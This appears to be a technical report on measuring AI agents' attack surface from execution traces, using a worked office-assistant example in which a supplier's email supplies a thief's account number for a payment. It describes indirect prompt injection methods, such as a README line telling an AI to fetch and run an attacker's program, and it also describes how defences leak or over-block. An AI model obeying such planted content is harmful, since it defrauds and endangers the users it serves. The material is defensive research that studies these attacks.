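# Security metrics computed from AI agents' execution traces: reachable attack surface and exploitability

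## Background: what an agent's trace records and what an attacker can reach

An AI agent is a large language model that uses software tools to carry out a task over several steps. Agents read email, edit files, run programs and spend money for their users, and much of what they read comes from strangers. Several researchers have proposed using an agent's execution trace, the log of what it read and did during a run, to measure the resulting risk. One such metric is the fraction of an agent's consequential actions that a stranger's text can influence. It is unclear how closely this metric tracks real security, because an agent may read hostile text and ignore it, and a log with no signs of trouble may come from an agent that nobody has attacked yet.

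### Agents, tool calls and traces

By itself, a language model only produces text. It acts through tools, which are functions, such as a mail client or a payment service, that ordinary software runs when the model requests them. The request, called a tool call, consists of the tool's name and its arguments, the values to pass to it. OpenTelemetry, an open project that sets formats for software logs, gives a minimal example in its *LLM call examples*. A user asks about the weather in Paris, and the model outputs a call to a tool named get_weather, with "Paris" as the location. The surrounding software runs the tool and passes the result back to the model, which picks the next step. Answering a colleague's email and completing a financial transaction, two examples from OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, work the same way.

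Dehghantanha (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of attacks on agents, describes the whole process as a loop: plan, select a tool, execute it, update the state. The loop ends when the agent has met its goal, used up its budget or refused to go on. Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, write the choice of one action as

$$a_t \sim f(\cdot \mid p, \mathrm{Tr}_{t-1}, M_t)$$

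Here $a_t$ is the action at step $t$, $f$ is the language model, $p$ is the user's request, $\mathrm{Tr}_{t-1}$ is the sequence of all earlier actions and their results, and $M_t$ is what the agent remembers from other tasks. The sign $\sim$ means that the model draws the action from a probability distribution, so the same history can lead to different actions. The terms to the right of the bar matter more for security, because everything the agent has read so far in the run is an input to every later decision, whoever wrote it.

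An execution trace is the ordered log of such a run. It records the inputs the agent read, its tool calls with their arguments and results, its memory operations, and policy decisions such as a filter blocking a call. Papers differ on what they include. *Agent-Sentry* (2026), which presents a defence that blocks tool calls unlike those in known legitimate runs, models the trace as the user's prompt and the sequence of calls, with a note on each call of where its arguments came from. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, also include retrieved documents, tool outputs, messages between agents and the final response. A security analyst also wants provenance, which a list of events alone does not give. Provenance is the record of which earlier inputs an action's content, or the choice of that action, came from.

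### An office assistant's run

Suppose a user asks an office assistant to file the emails from two suppliers, pay the invoices that are due, delete an old draft and report back. The assistant has tools for files, mail and payments. It also has a shell tool, which can run any command on the computer, but it never calls that tool. The trace has seven steps.

| Step | Tool call and arguments | Result | Role in the analysis |
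|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Create a file: the tracker | File created | Privileged effect |
| 2 | Read an email: supplier A's | A's text, with invoice figures | Untrusted input enters |
| 3 | Read an email: supplier B's | B's text, with an account number | Untrusted input enters |
| 4 | Write to the tracker: A's figures | Saved | Privileged effect |
| 5 | Send an email: the summary, to the user | Sent | Privileged effect |
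| 6 | Delete a file: the old draft the user named | Deleted | Privileged effect |
| 7 | Pay an invoice: to the account number in B's email | Paid | Privileged effect |

The last column is no part of the log. An analyst has to add it, and that takes two judgements.

Untrusted input is content that someone other than the user or the operator (the organisation running the agent) could have written. Supplier A's email is untrusted because A wrote it, even if it is honest. Siu and colleagues draw a similar distinction between authenticated sources, such as a logged-in user, and unauthenticated ones, such as web pages and external files. This distinction is harder to apply when content is copied from one source to another. After step 4, the user's tracker contains A's figures, so an agent that reopened it would be reading an outsider's content.

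The analyst also has to decide which actions count as privileged effects, meaning actions that have consequences outside the conversation and need the user's or operator's authority, such as sending, paying, deleting or running code. Five of the seven steps qualify. *MemLineage* (2026), a paper on protecting agents' memory, has a similar list of sensitive tools in its threat model: file writes, financial transfers, outbound web requests and code execution. Creating an empty tracker may seem out of place on the same list as a payment, and any metric that simply counts effects gives the two equal weight.

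Program analysts call these two kinds of step sources and sinks. A source is a step where untrusted input enters, a sink is a step where a privileged effect happens, and the analyst checks whether anything from a source can reach a sink. *Beyond Predefined Sinks* (2026), which applies this kind of analysis to the code of agents, warns that the operation alone does not determine its security meaning, because three tools can contain the same command-execution operation and still need different verdicts. In step 6, the agent deletes a draft that the user named, which is what the user wanted, but the same call would be sabotage if the agent made it because an email asked for it. The trace therefore has to show where the choice came from as well as what was deleted.

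Real logs often contain less than the table above. Under OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, a tool's name is a recommended entry, but its arguments and results are opt-in. By default, the logging software should not capture instructions, inputs or outputs, since these are sensitive and often large. A log of the office run would then contain only seven tool names in order. An analyst could see that a payment followed two emails, but not that the account number in the payment had appeared in B's email. These defaults may have changed, since the conventions now have their own repository, according to OpenTelemetry's *Moved*. OpenAI tells developers that it builds traces after an agent's turn ends, so a metric computed from such a trace is available only after the payment has been made.

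### Why the final output is not enough

Inspecting only the result of a run can miss an attack, although it takes much less work than inspecting the steps. In the office run, the tracker holds the right figures, the draft is gone and the user has a summary. All of that would still be true if the account number in step 7 belonged to a thief. Even an accurate summary could not have revealed the problem, because it went out at step 5, before the payment.

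Wang and colleagues point out that a correct answer does not show whether the tool calls behind it were justified, or how the agent's memory shaped its decisions. *LPS-Bench* (2026) reproduces a log in which an agent, with no attacker involved, settles on one group of attendees, adds seats to the cart and completes the booking with a payment method that nobody had confirmed. The final answer alone may not show when the agent committed to the booking. Unsafe runs that complete the task are also common under attack, making up 66% of the 6,560 test runs in *AgentS4D* (Zhou, Ke and colleagues, 2026).

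### The default attacker

What an attacker can reach depends on who the attacker is. This report assumes by default an outsider who can write content that the agent reads but controls neither the model nor the tools. *CounterSteer* (2026) describes this as the standard setting. Its attacker controls content in tool results but cannot change the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), the user's message, the tool descriptions or the servers. *AgentSecBench* (2026) uses much the same attacker and also assumes that the user's request is benign.

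This outsider mostly uses indirect prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in content the agent reads so that it acts for the attacker. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) points out that this requires no access to the channel between user and agent. The instructions can be in a web page, an email or a database record, as long as the agent reads it. Dehghantanha gives the example of a coding assistant whose user asks it to find trending Python projects and set one up. The assistant downloads a project whose README file, the introductory note that comes with most software, contains a line telling the AI to download and execute a program from the attacker's site. If the assistant's software pastes the README into the model's context without any safeguard, the model may treat the line as part of its task and call the shell.

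Dehghantanha calls this adversary the malicious content provider and lists four others: an outsider who talks to the agent directly, a supply-chain attacker who ships a malicious plug-in, an insider, and someone who has taken over a service the agent relies on. A reachability figure for the content provider does not cover the other four. The boundary between them can blur because "controls tool outputs" can mean either writing content that a tool returns or changing what the tool itself reports. Supplier B writes the text that the mail tool returns at step 3, but B cannot make the payment tool report a payment that never happened. *Risky-Bench* (Zheng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) separates these cases by access. An attacker with interface-level access, such as the default attacker, acts only through exposed inputs. One with state-level access can alter the agent's memory or what its tools return,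 and one with control-level access can rewrite its governing instructions.

Papers also differ in what they assume the attacker knows. Zhou and colleagues let the attacker prepare the planted text with knowledge of the task, the workspace and the software around the model. In *Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026), the attacker knows roughly which decisions its content will feed into but not what the user has asked for, so it cannot ensure that a given run reaches the decision it wants to corrupt. This is closer to the position of supplier B, which can guess that somebody's assistant will read the invoice but does not know whether that assistant will pay today.

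Zhang and colleagues also broaden the definition of injection, which directly affects step 7. Siu and colleagues define an indirect injection as a case in which the agent follows instructions from an unauthorised source and the resulting action does not serve the user's task. But a vendor can supply a wrong amount or recipient account number for a call that the task already requires, without giving the agent any instruction. Zhang and colleagues therefore count content as an attack when it is meant to influence a decision that its source has no authority to determine. In one of their cases, a buyer in a dispute submits evidence for a refund of $1,074.99, while the order record, which the user has named as the basis for the amount, authorises $899.99.

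Whether supplier B has authority over its own account number depends on the user's request. If the user said to pay the account on file, B has no authority to change it, and a different number in B's email is an attack. If the user said to pay whatever account is listed on the invoice, the email is the designated source, and Zhang and colleagues would class a false number in it as misinformation. In both cases, the money ends up in the same account, and the path through the trace runs from the email at step 3 to the payment at step 7.

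### What could be reached, what was reached, what does harm

The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, defines a system's attack surface as the set of points on its boundary where an attacker can try to enter, cause an effect or extract data. Zheng and colleagues adapt the term to agents, defining it as an interface through which an adversary with a stated level of access can influence the agent's behaviour while it runs. For example, an attacker can send input to the office assistant through its inbox and extract data through its outgoing mail.

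People tend to conflate three questions about this attack surface: what an attacker could reach given the agent's design, what outside content did reach in a particular run, and what an attacker could turn into harm.

The shell shows why the agent's design has to be assessed separately from any single run. It doesn't appear in the trace because the assistant didn't need it in that run. An attacker could still reach it, since an email with a line like the one in the README might lead the assistant to call it in a later run. Finding it takes a list of the agent's tools and permissions, or a great many traces. A low figure from a single run can mean that the agent is carefully designed, or only that the emails in that run gave it little reason to use its tools.

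The trace is the right evidence for the run itself, but deciding what was reachable also requires a rule. A privileged effect is "reachable" if untrusted input can influence it. B's account number clearly reached the payment, though nobody was attacking. Step 6 is less clear. Both emails were already in the model's context when it deleted the draft, so they were inputs to that decision under Siu and colleagues' formula, but the file's name came from the user. An analyst who counts everything in the context will call step 6 reachable, while one who follows copied values will not, so a claim of reachability is incomplete unless it states the rule used. The choice of rule can also change the reachable-effect fraction, which is the number of reachable privileged effects divided by the number of all privileged effects counted, even if the agent stays the same.

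Whether a reachable path leads to harm depends on facts that are mostly missing from the trace of a run without an attack. Exploitability is how likely a specified attacker is to turn a reachable path into harm, and how much effort or money that would take. For step 7, it depends on whether the assistant would accept an account number that differs from last month's, whether the payment service checks the payee's name, and whether a person approves transfers above some amount. Zhou and colleagues likewise record whether the agent came into contact with the planted text separately from whether it then did anything unsafe, and they do not count contact alone as a failure.

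## Definitions: the metrics proposed and what they compute on one trace

Dehghantanha and Homayoun define eight security metrics for agents. An analyst would compute six of them from logs, although some need many runs or a staged incident. The other two are privilege-escalation distance, which needs a diagram of the agent that the analyst draws by hand, and patch half-life, which needs data on a fleet of deployments. Dehghantanha and Homayoun also outline what they call a conceptual test harness, but they report no measurements.

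*Clawed and Dangerous* (2026), a review of 50 papers, proposes a scorecard of eight metrics for agent platforms, but six of them have no coverage in the ten benchmarks it examines. It also finds that no existing benchmark directly measures whether an agent has more permissions than it should.

Because so few values have been measured, a small example is the easiest way to see how the metrics behave. Suppose the user in the office run told the assistant to pay suppliers at the account on file, but supplier B's email gave a different account. Of the seven steps, only the payment at step 7 then breaks the user's instructions.

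### Rates over scenarios and actions

The unsafe action rate (UAR) is the share of test scenarios in which the agent breaks policy. The policy adherence rate (PAR) is the share of executed actions that comply with policy:

$$\mathrm{UAR} = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} 1\{\text{violation}(s)\} \qquad\qquad \mathrm{PAR} = \frac{\sum_{a \in A} 1\{\text{compliant}(a)\}}{|A|}$$

Here $S$ is the set of test scenarios, $A$ is the set of executed actions, and $1\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

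On its own, the office run has a UAR of 1 and a PAR of 6/7, or about 0.86. If the assistant had also opened 13 harmless files before it paid, the thief would have received the same money, but PAR would have risen to 19/20, or 0.95. An agent that reads a lot will score well on PAR almost regardless of what it does with its few dangerous tools.

UAR stays at 1 however many files the assistant opens, but a tester can lower it by adding benign scenarios, which the set $S$ includes. If the office run is one of 20 scenarios and nothing could go wrong in the other 19, UAR is 1/20. Dehghantanha and Homayoun suggest a fixed number of trials for each type of attack, for example 100, which would mostly prevent this. UAR also counts a run with one bad payment the same as a run with ten.

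The out-of-role action rate (OORAR) compares each action with a role contract $C$, a list of the actions and parameters that the agent's role allows:

$$\mathrm{OORAR} = \frac{\#\{a \in A : \neg\,\mathrm{Allowed}_C(a)\}}{|A|}$$

If the contract permits the assistant to pay any invoice, the payment to the thief is within its role and OORAR is 0/7. If it permits payments only to accounts in the supplier register, OORAR is 1/7. A score of zero can therefore mean that the agent behaved well or that the contract is loose. If an organisation uses one document as both its policy and its role contract, OORAR equals 1 − PAR and adds no information.

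All three rates depend on someone labelling the violations. In the office run, the trace contains the account that the assistant paid but not the account on file, which an analyst would have to look up elsewhere before calling step 7 a violation.

### Distance on a threat graph

Privilege-escalation distance (PED) is the length of the shortest route from an untrusted input to a privileged action. The analyst draws a graph $G$ whose nodes are stages of the agent's pipeline, with an arrow from each stage to every stage it is allowed to influence. If $U$ is the set of untrusted inputs and $\Pi$ the set of privileged actions, then

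$$\mathrm{PED} = \min_{u \in U,\ \pi \in \Pi} \mathrm{dist}_G(u, \pi)$$

where $\mathrm{dist}_G$ counts the arrows along the shortest path. Dehghantanha and Homayoun interpret a higher PED as more barriers to escalation.

A simple graph of the office assistant has one arrow from the inbox to the model and one from the model to each of four tools: files, mail, payments and the shell. Its PED is 2. Another analyst might draw the model as two nodes, one that plans and one that writes the tool call, which would raise PED to 3 without any change to the software. Requiring a person to approve every privileged call would add a real barrier, and it would also raise PED from 2 to 3. Every arrow has a weight of 1 by default. An analyst could give the approval step a higher weight, but the score would then depend on the analyst's choice of weights.

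PED is also a minimum, so it does not reflect how many paths there are. Removing the shell, the assistant's most powerful tool, may be the most useful change the operator could make, but PED would stay at 2 because the path to the payment tool would be as short as before.

Researchers in network security ran into the same problems earlier. Idika and Bhargava (2012), in *Extending Attack Graph-Based Security Metrics and Aggregating Their Application*, study attack graphs, which show how an attacker can chain known vulnerabilities to reach a target. They compare a network that has seven one-step routes to the target with a safer one that has a single one-step route and whose other routes are longer. The shortest-path metric is 1 for both, so it would not change if the safer network slowly degraded into the other. They also point out that path length depends on whether the engineer counts exploits,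 conditions or both.

They propose using several metrics together. One is the mean path length divided by the number of paths, where a smaller value means a less secure network. The office assistant has four paths of length 2, so it scores 2/4, or 0.5. Removing the shell raises the score to 2/3, or about 0.67, so this metric does reflect the improvement. However, keeping the shell and splitting the model into two nodes raises it to 3/4, so redrawing the diagram still improves the score more than removing the most dangerous tool does.

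A graph built from the trace would leave less room for this. *Agent-Sentry* turns each recorded run into a provenance graph, and an analyst could measure distances on that graph instead of on a drawing. The level of detail would then depend on how the logging software divides a run into steps, but at least the software divides every run it logs in the same way.

### Retrieval, cost and response time

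The retrieval risk score (RRS) rates a bundle $B$ of documents that the agent has retrieved:

$$\mathrm{RRS}(B) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \alpha_i\, r(d_i)$$

Each document $d_i$ has a risk $r(d_i)$, based on features such as how far the operator trusts its source and whether it contains instructions. The weights $\alpha_i$ sum to 1 and represent how much the agent relied on each document, measured, for example, by its share of the citations. Dehghantanha and Homayoun suggest asking for human approval when the score is high.

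Suppose the two emails are scored as a bundle. A's email has a risk of 0.1, B's has a risk of 0.9 because of the unfamiliar account number, and the assistant took 80% of its material from A. The score is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.26, which might well be low enough to skip the approval. But the payment relied entirely on B for the account number, and scoring each action separately would show this reliance that the bundle's average hides.

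Cost-exploit susceptibility (CES) is the expected loss when an attacker follows a given strategy for $T$ steps:

$$\mathrm{CES} = \mathbb{E}\big[\,c(a_1) + c(a_2) + \dots + c(a_T)\,\big]$$

The function $c$ gives the price of each action, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all the ways the run could go. A single trace gives one value of the sum, so estimating the average takes many runs against a specified attacker. Dehghantanha and Homayoun list prices for API calls (requests to other software), computing, storage and outgoing data. With those prices, step 7 costs whatever the payment service charges for one request, and the money that went to the thief doesn't count unless the analyst adds it to $c$. In this form, CES measures how much an attacker can increase the operator's bills and captures little of the loss from fraud.

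The last two metrics measure how quickly people respond:

$$\mathrm{TTC} = t_{\text{contain}} - t_{\text{start}} \qquad\qquad N(t_0 + \mathrm{PHL}) = \tfrac{1}{2} N(t_0)$$

Time-to-contain (TTC) runs from the start of an incident until an automatic switch or an operator stops it. If the bad payment went out at 9:05 and the operator froze the assistant at 11:35, TTC is two and a half hours. An ordinary trace has no containment time, so Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose drills in which testers set off something safe but detectable, such as an endless loop, and report the median and the slowest cases. Nobody seems to be doing this systematically, since none of the ten benchmarks reviewed in *Clawed and Dangerous* covers the related measure of mean time to recovery.

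Patch half-life (PHL) is the time until half of the deployments with a known flaw have a fix. If 400 deployments have the flaw when it becomes public and 200 still have it nine days later, the half-life is nine days, even if the remaining 200 stay vulnerable for a year. A single agent's trace doesn't record how many deployments have the flaw or when they are fixed, so PHL can't be computed from one trace.

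### The reachable-effect fraction, computed four ways

None of these eight metrics is a count of the privileged effects that an outsider can influence. The reachable-effect fraction is. Let $E$ be the set of privileged effects in a trace and let $R$ be a rule that decides whether an effect is reachable from untrusted input. Then

$$F_R = \frac{|\{e \in E : R(e)\}|}{|E|}$$

Reading a file is not a privileged effect, so the 13 harmless reads that made PAR look better make no difference here. The result depends heavily on the choice of $R$. The table applies four rules to the five privileged effects of the office run. The harm in the last column is that money goes to an account the user did not choose.

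| Privileged effect | Availability: the tool is there and nothing blocks it | Order: it follows an untrusted read | Influence: its content or choice came from untrusted input | Harm: that influence can cause the stated harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1: create the tracker | Yes | No | No | No |
| Step 4: write A's figures | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Step 5: send the summary to the user | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
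| Step 6: delete the draft | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Step 7: pay B's invoice | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Fraction** | **5/5** | **4/5** | **3/5** | **1/5** |

**Availability.** Under this rule, an effect is reachable if an agent that has read an outsider's text could make the same kind of call without being blocked. The office assistant's design blocks none of its tools, so the fraction is 5/5. The rule measures what the agent's configuration allows, so the fraction would be 5/5 even if the model never obeyed an outsider's instructions.

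TRUSTFALL, a proof-of-concept benchmark for agents in companies, uses a similar idea. Its transitive privilege ratio is the number of consequential actions that an agent's permissions allow, divided by the number listed in the access review. In one scenario, an agent has to sort an open support ticket. The review lists one action, updating a ticket, but the permissions also allow the agent to create tickets and send email, so the ratio is 3/1. All four models tested avoided the harmful action in that scenario, but the ratio stayed at 3 because it depends only on the permissions. If an access review of the office assistant listed the five kinds of action in the run, the ratio would be 6/5, because the permissions also allow it to use the shell. The reachable-effect fraction leaves out the shell because the assistant never called it.

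The **order** rule counts an effect as reachable if it comes after any untrusted read. Only the creation of the tracker comes before the emails, so the fraction is 4/5. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) uses this rule as part of a defence. It treats the model as contaminated at time $t$ if the model has read an untrusted source at any time up to $t$, and it treats everything the model writes afterwards as tainted, because no general procedure can decide whether a text the model has read influenced its later decisions. The rule counts every effect that the emails influenced, but also many that they did not.

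Step 6, the deletion the user asked for, is one of those. The fraction also depends on the order of the steps. If the assistant had created the tracker after reading the emails, the fraction would have been 5/5 with no change in risk. In a long session, it tends towards 1. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes the same problem in defences that put one trust label on the agent's whole context. These defences can quickly become too restrictive. One solution is to store untrusted tool results in variables that the planning model can refer to but not read. The planning model then stays uncontaminated, and deleting the draft would no longer count.

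**Influence.** Under this rule, an effect counts if its content, or the decision to carry it out, came from untrusted input. The notation in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) fits this rule well because it labels the tool and each argument of a call separately. Step 7 counts because the account number and the information that an invoice was due both came from B's email. Steps 4 and 5 count because they contain the suppliers' figures. Step 6 does not count, since both the decision and the file name came from the user. The fraction is 3/5.

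To apply the rule, an analyst has to know what influenced what. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) describes the task as rebuilding a graph from untrusted inputs to privileged calls, and notes that agents routinely paraphrase, summarise or translate what they read. The summary in step 5 might share no phrases with the emails, so an analyst who only searched for copied text could miss the link and report 2/5. Experiments with labelled traces are needed to measure how well software can recover such links automatically.

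**Harm.** Here, the influence must also be able to cause a harm that the analyst has stated in advance. *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides a way to draw this line by giving each argument of a tool call a role. If a user asks an agent to summarise a web page and email the summary to the boss, the page may determine the email's body (content) but not its recipient (target). The paper's monitor requires more trust for targets, commands and credentials than for content. In the office run, the suppliers' figures in the tracker and the summary are content, and the summary's recipient is the user. Only the account number in step 7 is a target that came from an outsider, so the fraction is 1/5.

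That result depends on which harm the analyst states. If the harm were a false figure in the company's records, step 4 would count as well. Fan and colleagues explicitly exclude harmful text inside a permitted content argument. They also exclude attacks in which the model calls a dangerous tool with trusted arguments. For example, if B's email had persuaded the assistant to delete the draft, but the file name still came from the user, a check of the arguments would miss the attack.

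The same seven steps give 100%, 80%, 60% or 20%, depending on the rule used. None of these figures is a mistake, but a vendor could publish the 20% and a critic the 100%, and a reader couldn't compare them without knowing the rules. Comparing two agents under one rule is safer, if both are given the same kinds of task and "privileged effect" is defined the same way for both.

The 1/5 shows only where the stated harm is possible, so it is also not a success rate. *Can Agents Trust Their Skills?* (2026), which tests agents with hostile add-on instructions, does compute an attack success rate. It first finds the taint-confirmed paths, along which marked attacker content reached a sensitive operation, and then computes the share of them on which the testers produced verified harm. The office run can't supply such a rate, because finding out which paths work would take repeated attacks on each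 one.

The reachable-effect fraction has its own problem with dilution. If the assistant had written A's figures into the tracker one cell at a time, with ten calls instead of one, there would be 14 privileged effects instead of 5. The influence fraction would rise from 3/5 to 12/14, or 86%, and the harm fraction would fall from 1/5 to 1/14, or 7%, even though the finished tracker and the payment would be the same.

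The harm fraction leaves out any effect that an attacker prevents. If hidden text in A's email had caused the assistant not to pay B, a legitimate supplier, the missing payment would appear in neither the numerator nor the denominator, and the harm fraction would be 0/4.

### Weighting effects by harm

All the fractions so far count a tracker edit and a payment equally. *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) instead weights each action. It tests the defence that allows or denies an agent's tool calls. For every task, it generates calls the task does not need and records which ones the defence would allow. These include calls that no run has made, so it measures privilege that a trace alone would miss. In one banking task, the agent has to update the rent in a standing order, and a planted instruction tells it to use the same tool on a different standing order, with the attacker's account.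 A defence that checks only tool names must either allow both calls or deny both.

Over-privilege leakage (OPL) is the weighted share of unneeded calls that the defence allows:

$$\mathrm{OPL} = \frac{\sum_{c \in C^-} w(c)\, 1\{d(c) = \text{allow}\}}{\sum_{c \in C^-} w(c)}$$

$C^-$ is the set of unneeded calls, $d(c)$ is the defence's decision on call $c$, and $w(c)$ is the call's weight. The weight is 1 for a reversible read or draft that affects only the user, 3 for a reversible action that affects someone else, 9 for an irreversible action that affects only the user, and 27 for an irreversible action that affects someone else or moves money.

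The reachable-effect fraction can use the same weights. In the office run, the two tracker steps weigh 1 each, the email to the user and the deletion weigh 9 each, and the payment weighs 27, for a total of 47. The influence fraction rises from 60% to 37/47, or 79%. The harm fraction rises from 20% to 27/47, or 57%, which is closer to how serious the user would consider the harm. Splitting the tracker edit into ten calls now has less effect, lowering the harm fraction only to 27/56, or 48%.

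The weights 1, 3, 9 and 27 are a choice, so Sharma and colleagues tested whether other weights would change their ranking of defences. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical. Tau was at least 0.78 for every alternative in which weights still increased with harm, and lowest, at 0.67, when they dropped the weights. For example, with Anthropic's Sonnet-5 as the deciding model, the defence Permission Assistant has lower weighted leakage than CaMeL (0.081 against 0.090) but almost twice the unweighted leakage (0.207 against 0.110), because the unneeded calls it lets through are mostly minor. The ranking therefore depends less on the exact weights than on whether they increase with harm. Deciding how severe a particular outcome is takes more work, and attack experiments have their own ways of grading it.

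### Counting visible tools, and the work that goes undone

An operator can also reduce the attack surface by hiding tools from the agent until it needs them. Iyer and Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, propose three measures for this. Let $V_t$ be the set of tools that the agent can see at step $t$. Each tool $i$ has a risk level $\rho_i$ (low, medium or high) and a set $\alpha_i$ of facts that must be established before the agent may use it, such as a confirmed recipient. Let $s_t$ be the set of facts established so far. Then

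$$\mathrm{AS}(V_t) = |\{i \in V_t : \rho_i \neq \text{low}\}|$$

$$\mathrm{UE}(V_t) = |\{i \in V_t : \rho_i \neq \text{low} \text{ and } \alpha_i \not\subseteq s_t\}|$$

$$\mathrm{WAS}(V_t) = \sum_{i \in V_t} \mathrm{risk}(\rho_i), \qquad \mathrm{risk} = 0,\ 1,\ 4 \text{ for low, medium, high}$$

The attack surface (AS) is the number of visible tools with medium or high risk. Unauthorised exposure (UE) counts only those whose required facts are still missing. The weighted attack surface (WAS) adds up the risk of every visible tool.

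For the office assistant, the two tools for creating and editing files would probably be medium risk, and the four for deleting files, sending email, paying and running commands would be high risk. That gives AS = 6 and WAS = 2 × 1 + 4 × 4 = 18 at every step. Removing the shell reduces these to 5 and 14, whereas PED did not change. If payments require a confirmed account, the payment tool counts towards UE for the whole run, because nobody confirms B's account. Computing any of these metrics requires a log of which tools the agent could see at each step, as well as which ones it called.

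An operator can bring all three measures to zero by hiding every medium- or high-risk tool, but the assistant could not then pay, send or file anything. Iyer and Babu therefore add two checks. Gold-tool exposure is the share of steps at which the tool the task needs next is visible. The over-block rate is the share of tasks requiring authorisation that fail because the agent never saw a tool it legitimately needed.

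The experiment compared several ways of choosing the visible tools on 182 tasks with a simulated agent. Causal filtering shows only tools that bring the agent closer to its goal. The proposed method, risk-aware gating, also hides risky tools until the required facts are available. Its setting λ controls how strongly it avoids risky tools when planning a route to the goal. AS and WAS in the table are averages per step.

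| Method | Tasks completed | AS | WAS | Gold-tool exposure | Over-block rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tools visible | 1.00 | 26.00 | 95.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Causal filtering | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.88 | 0.00 |
| Risk-aware gating, λ = 0.5 | 0.89 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| Risk-aware gating, λ = 2 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0.94 | 0.00 |

Setting λ = 0.5 gives the smallest surface but blocks half of the tasks that require authorisation. When λ is low, the method plans a short route through a dangerous tool, then withholds that tool because nobody has authorised it, so the task stalls. With λ = 2, it plans a longer route that includes the authorising step. Unauthorised exposure is zero at both settings, so the smaller surface at λ = 0.5 does not reduce it.

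Gold-tool exposure would not have revealed the problem either, because it is 0.88 both for λ = 0.5 and for causal filtering, which completed every task. The over-block rate does reveal it, because it depends on whether tasks fail. Iyer and Babu wrote the tasks, risk labels and attacks behind these results, so the sizes of the differences may not carry over to real agents, but the conclusion that a smaller surface can mean a broken agent doesn't depend on those sizes.

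Sharma and colleagues pair their leakage score with sufficiency, the share of required calls that a defence allows, averaged over tasks. A defence that denies everything has a perfect leakage of 0 but a sufficiency of 0, and one that allows everything scores 1 on both. They also report over-restriction, the share of optional calls that a defence refuses, where an optional call is one the task is entitled to make but does not need. One baseline, a list of permitted tool names, had a sufficiency of 1 but a leakage of 0.355. Another list, written from the benchmark's own solutions, also fixed the arguments and had a leakage of 0.002 and a sufficiency of 0.91. A defence can therefore combine low leakage with high sufficiency in principle, but none of the five they measured came close.

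*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) proposes also measuring the burden on users and the delay, and notes that the field has no agreed criteria. For instance, an approval prompt before every payment might have saved the money in step 7, but a user who sees fifty such prompts a day may stop reading them.

Even sufficiency does not replace running the tasks. With Sonnet-5 as the deciding model, the defences Progent and AC4A had leakages of 0.103 and 0.111, a difference well within the noise, since AC4A's leakage ranged from 0.096 to 0.136 over three identical runs. But agents completed 88% of benign tasks behind Progent and 51% behind AC4A. CaMeL had slightly lower sufficiency than AC4A (0.700 against 0.715), yet it reduced task completion by 22 percentage points, while AC4A reduced it by 35. Sharma and colleagues explain that each refusal lowers sufficiency by one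 call, wherever it falls in the task, while the first refusal that breaks the chain of steps makes the whole task fail.

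## Theory: what a reachability number can prove

Operators usually compute a reachable-effect fraction to learn about future runs. A log of past runs tends to omit some effects an attacker can reach, while a diagram of what the agent's design permits tends to include some that an attacker can't.

### A lower bound and an upper bound

The comparison is easier with kinds of effect than with individual effects. Let $K$ be the office assistant's six tools that cause privileged effects, from creating files to running commands. An outsider's text can influence some subset of them, $K_{\text{real}}$, in at least one possible run. The analyst has found such influence in the logs for $K_{\text{seen}}$, and the agent's design permits a path from an untrusted source to $K_{\text{allowed}}$. Then

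$$\frac{|K_{\text{seen}}|}{|K|} \;\le\; \frac{|K_{\text{real}}|}{|K|} \;\le\; \frac{|K_{\text{allowed}}|}{|K|}$$

In the office run, the suppliers' text influenced an edit, an email and a payment, so the lower bound is 3/6. The design blocks nothing, so the upper bound is 6/6. The run alone can't narrow the range between them.

The lower bound works because one observed case is enough to show that something is possible. More logs can only raise it, and the true value may be higher because an attacker can cause runs that nobody has logged, such as one that uses the shell. The bound can be too high if the analyst infers influence where there was none. For example, the order rule would count the deletion of the draft and raise the bound to 4/6, even if the emails had nothing to do with the deletion. Logs from an older version of the agent can also make the bound too high, because the operator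 may have removed a tool since. The fraction for a single trace is not a lower bound, because its denominator contains only the effects that happened. A run in which the assistant reads an invoice and pays it scores 1/1, even if an attacker can reach none of the other five tools.

The upper bound is often close to 100% because paths in the graph run through a model. According to *Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), an analyst without a description of what happens inside a model call must assume either that every input influences the output, which overstates the flow, or that none does, which understates it. Only the first assumption is safe, so *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) treats the output as carrying the labels of all the inputs. It warns that every piece of data soon ends up with every label. Under this rule, once the office assistant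 has read one email, every tool it can still call counts as reachable.

This assumption is mostly right for a single model call. *Sightline* (Xu, Li et al., 2026) examined calls from 2,103 families of open-source repositories and found that only 12–14% of the inputs did not reach the output.

The upper bound fails if the graph is missing a real path. Memory is a common cause. In one example from *Ghost in the Agent*, an agent stores a document's contents on day 1 and uses them in a report on day 4, so a graph that starts over each session has no arrow from the document to the report. A shell command can also read a file without its contents entering the model's context, and a graph of that context would omit the file.

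### Noninterference

The property that would settle the question is noninterference, which means that changing the untrusted input leaves the protected action unchanged. Let $A(t, u)$ be the probability distribution of the agent's protected actions when the trusted input is $t$ and the untrusted input is $u$. Noninterference requires

$$A(t, u) = A(t, u') \quad \text{for all } t,\ u,\ u'$$

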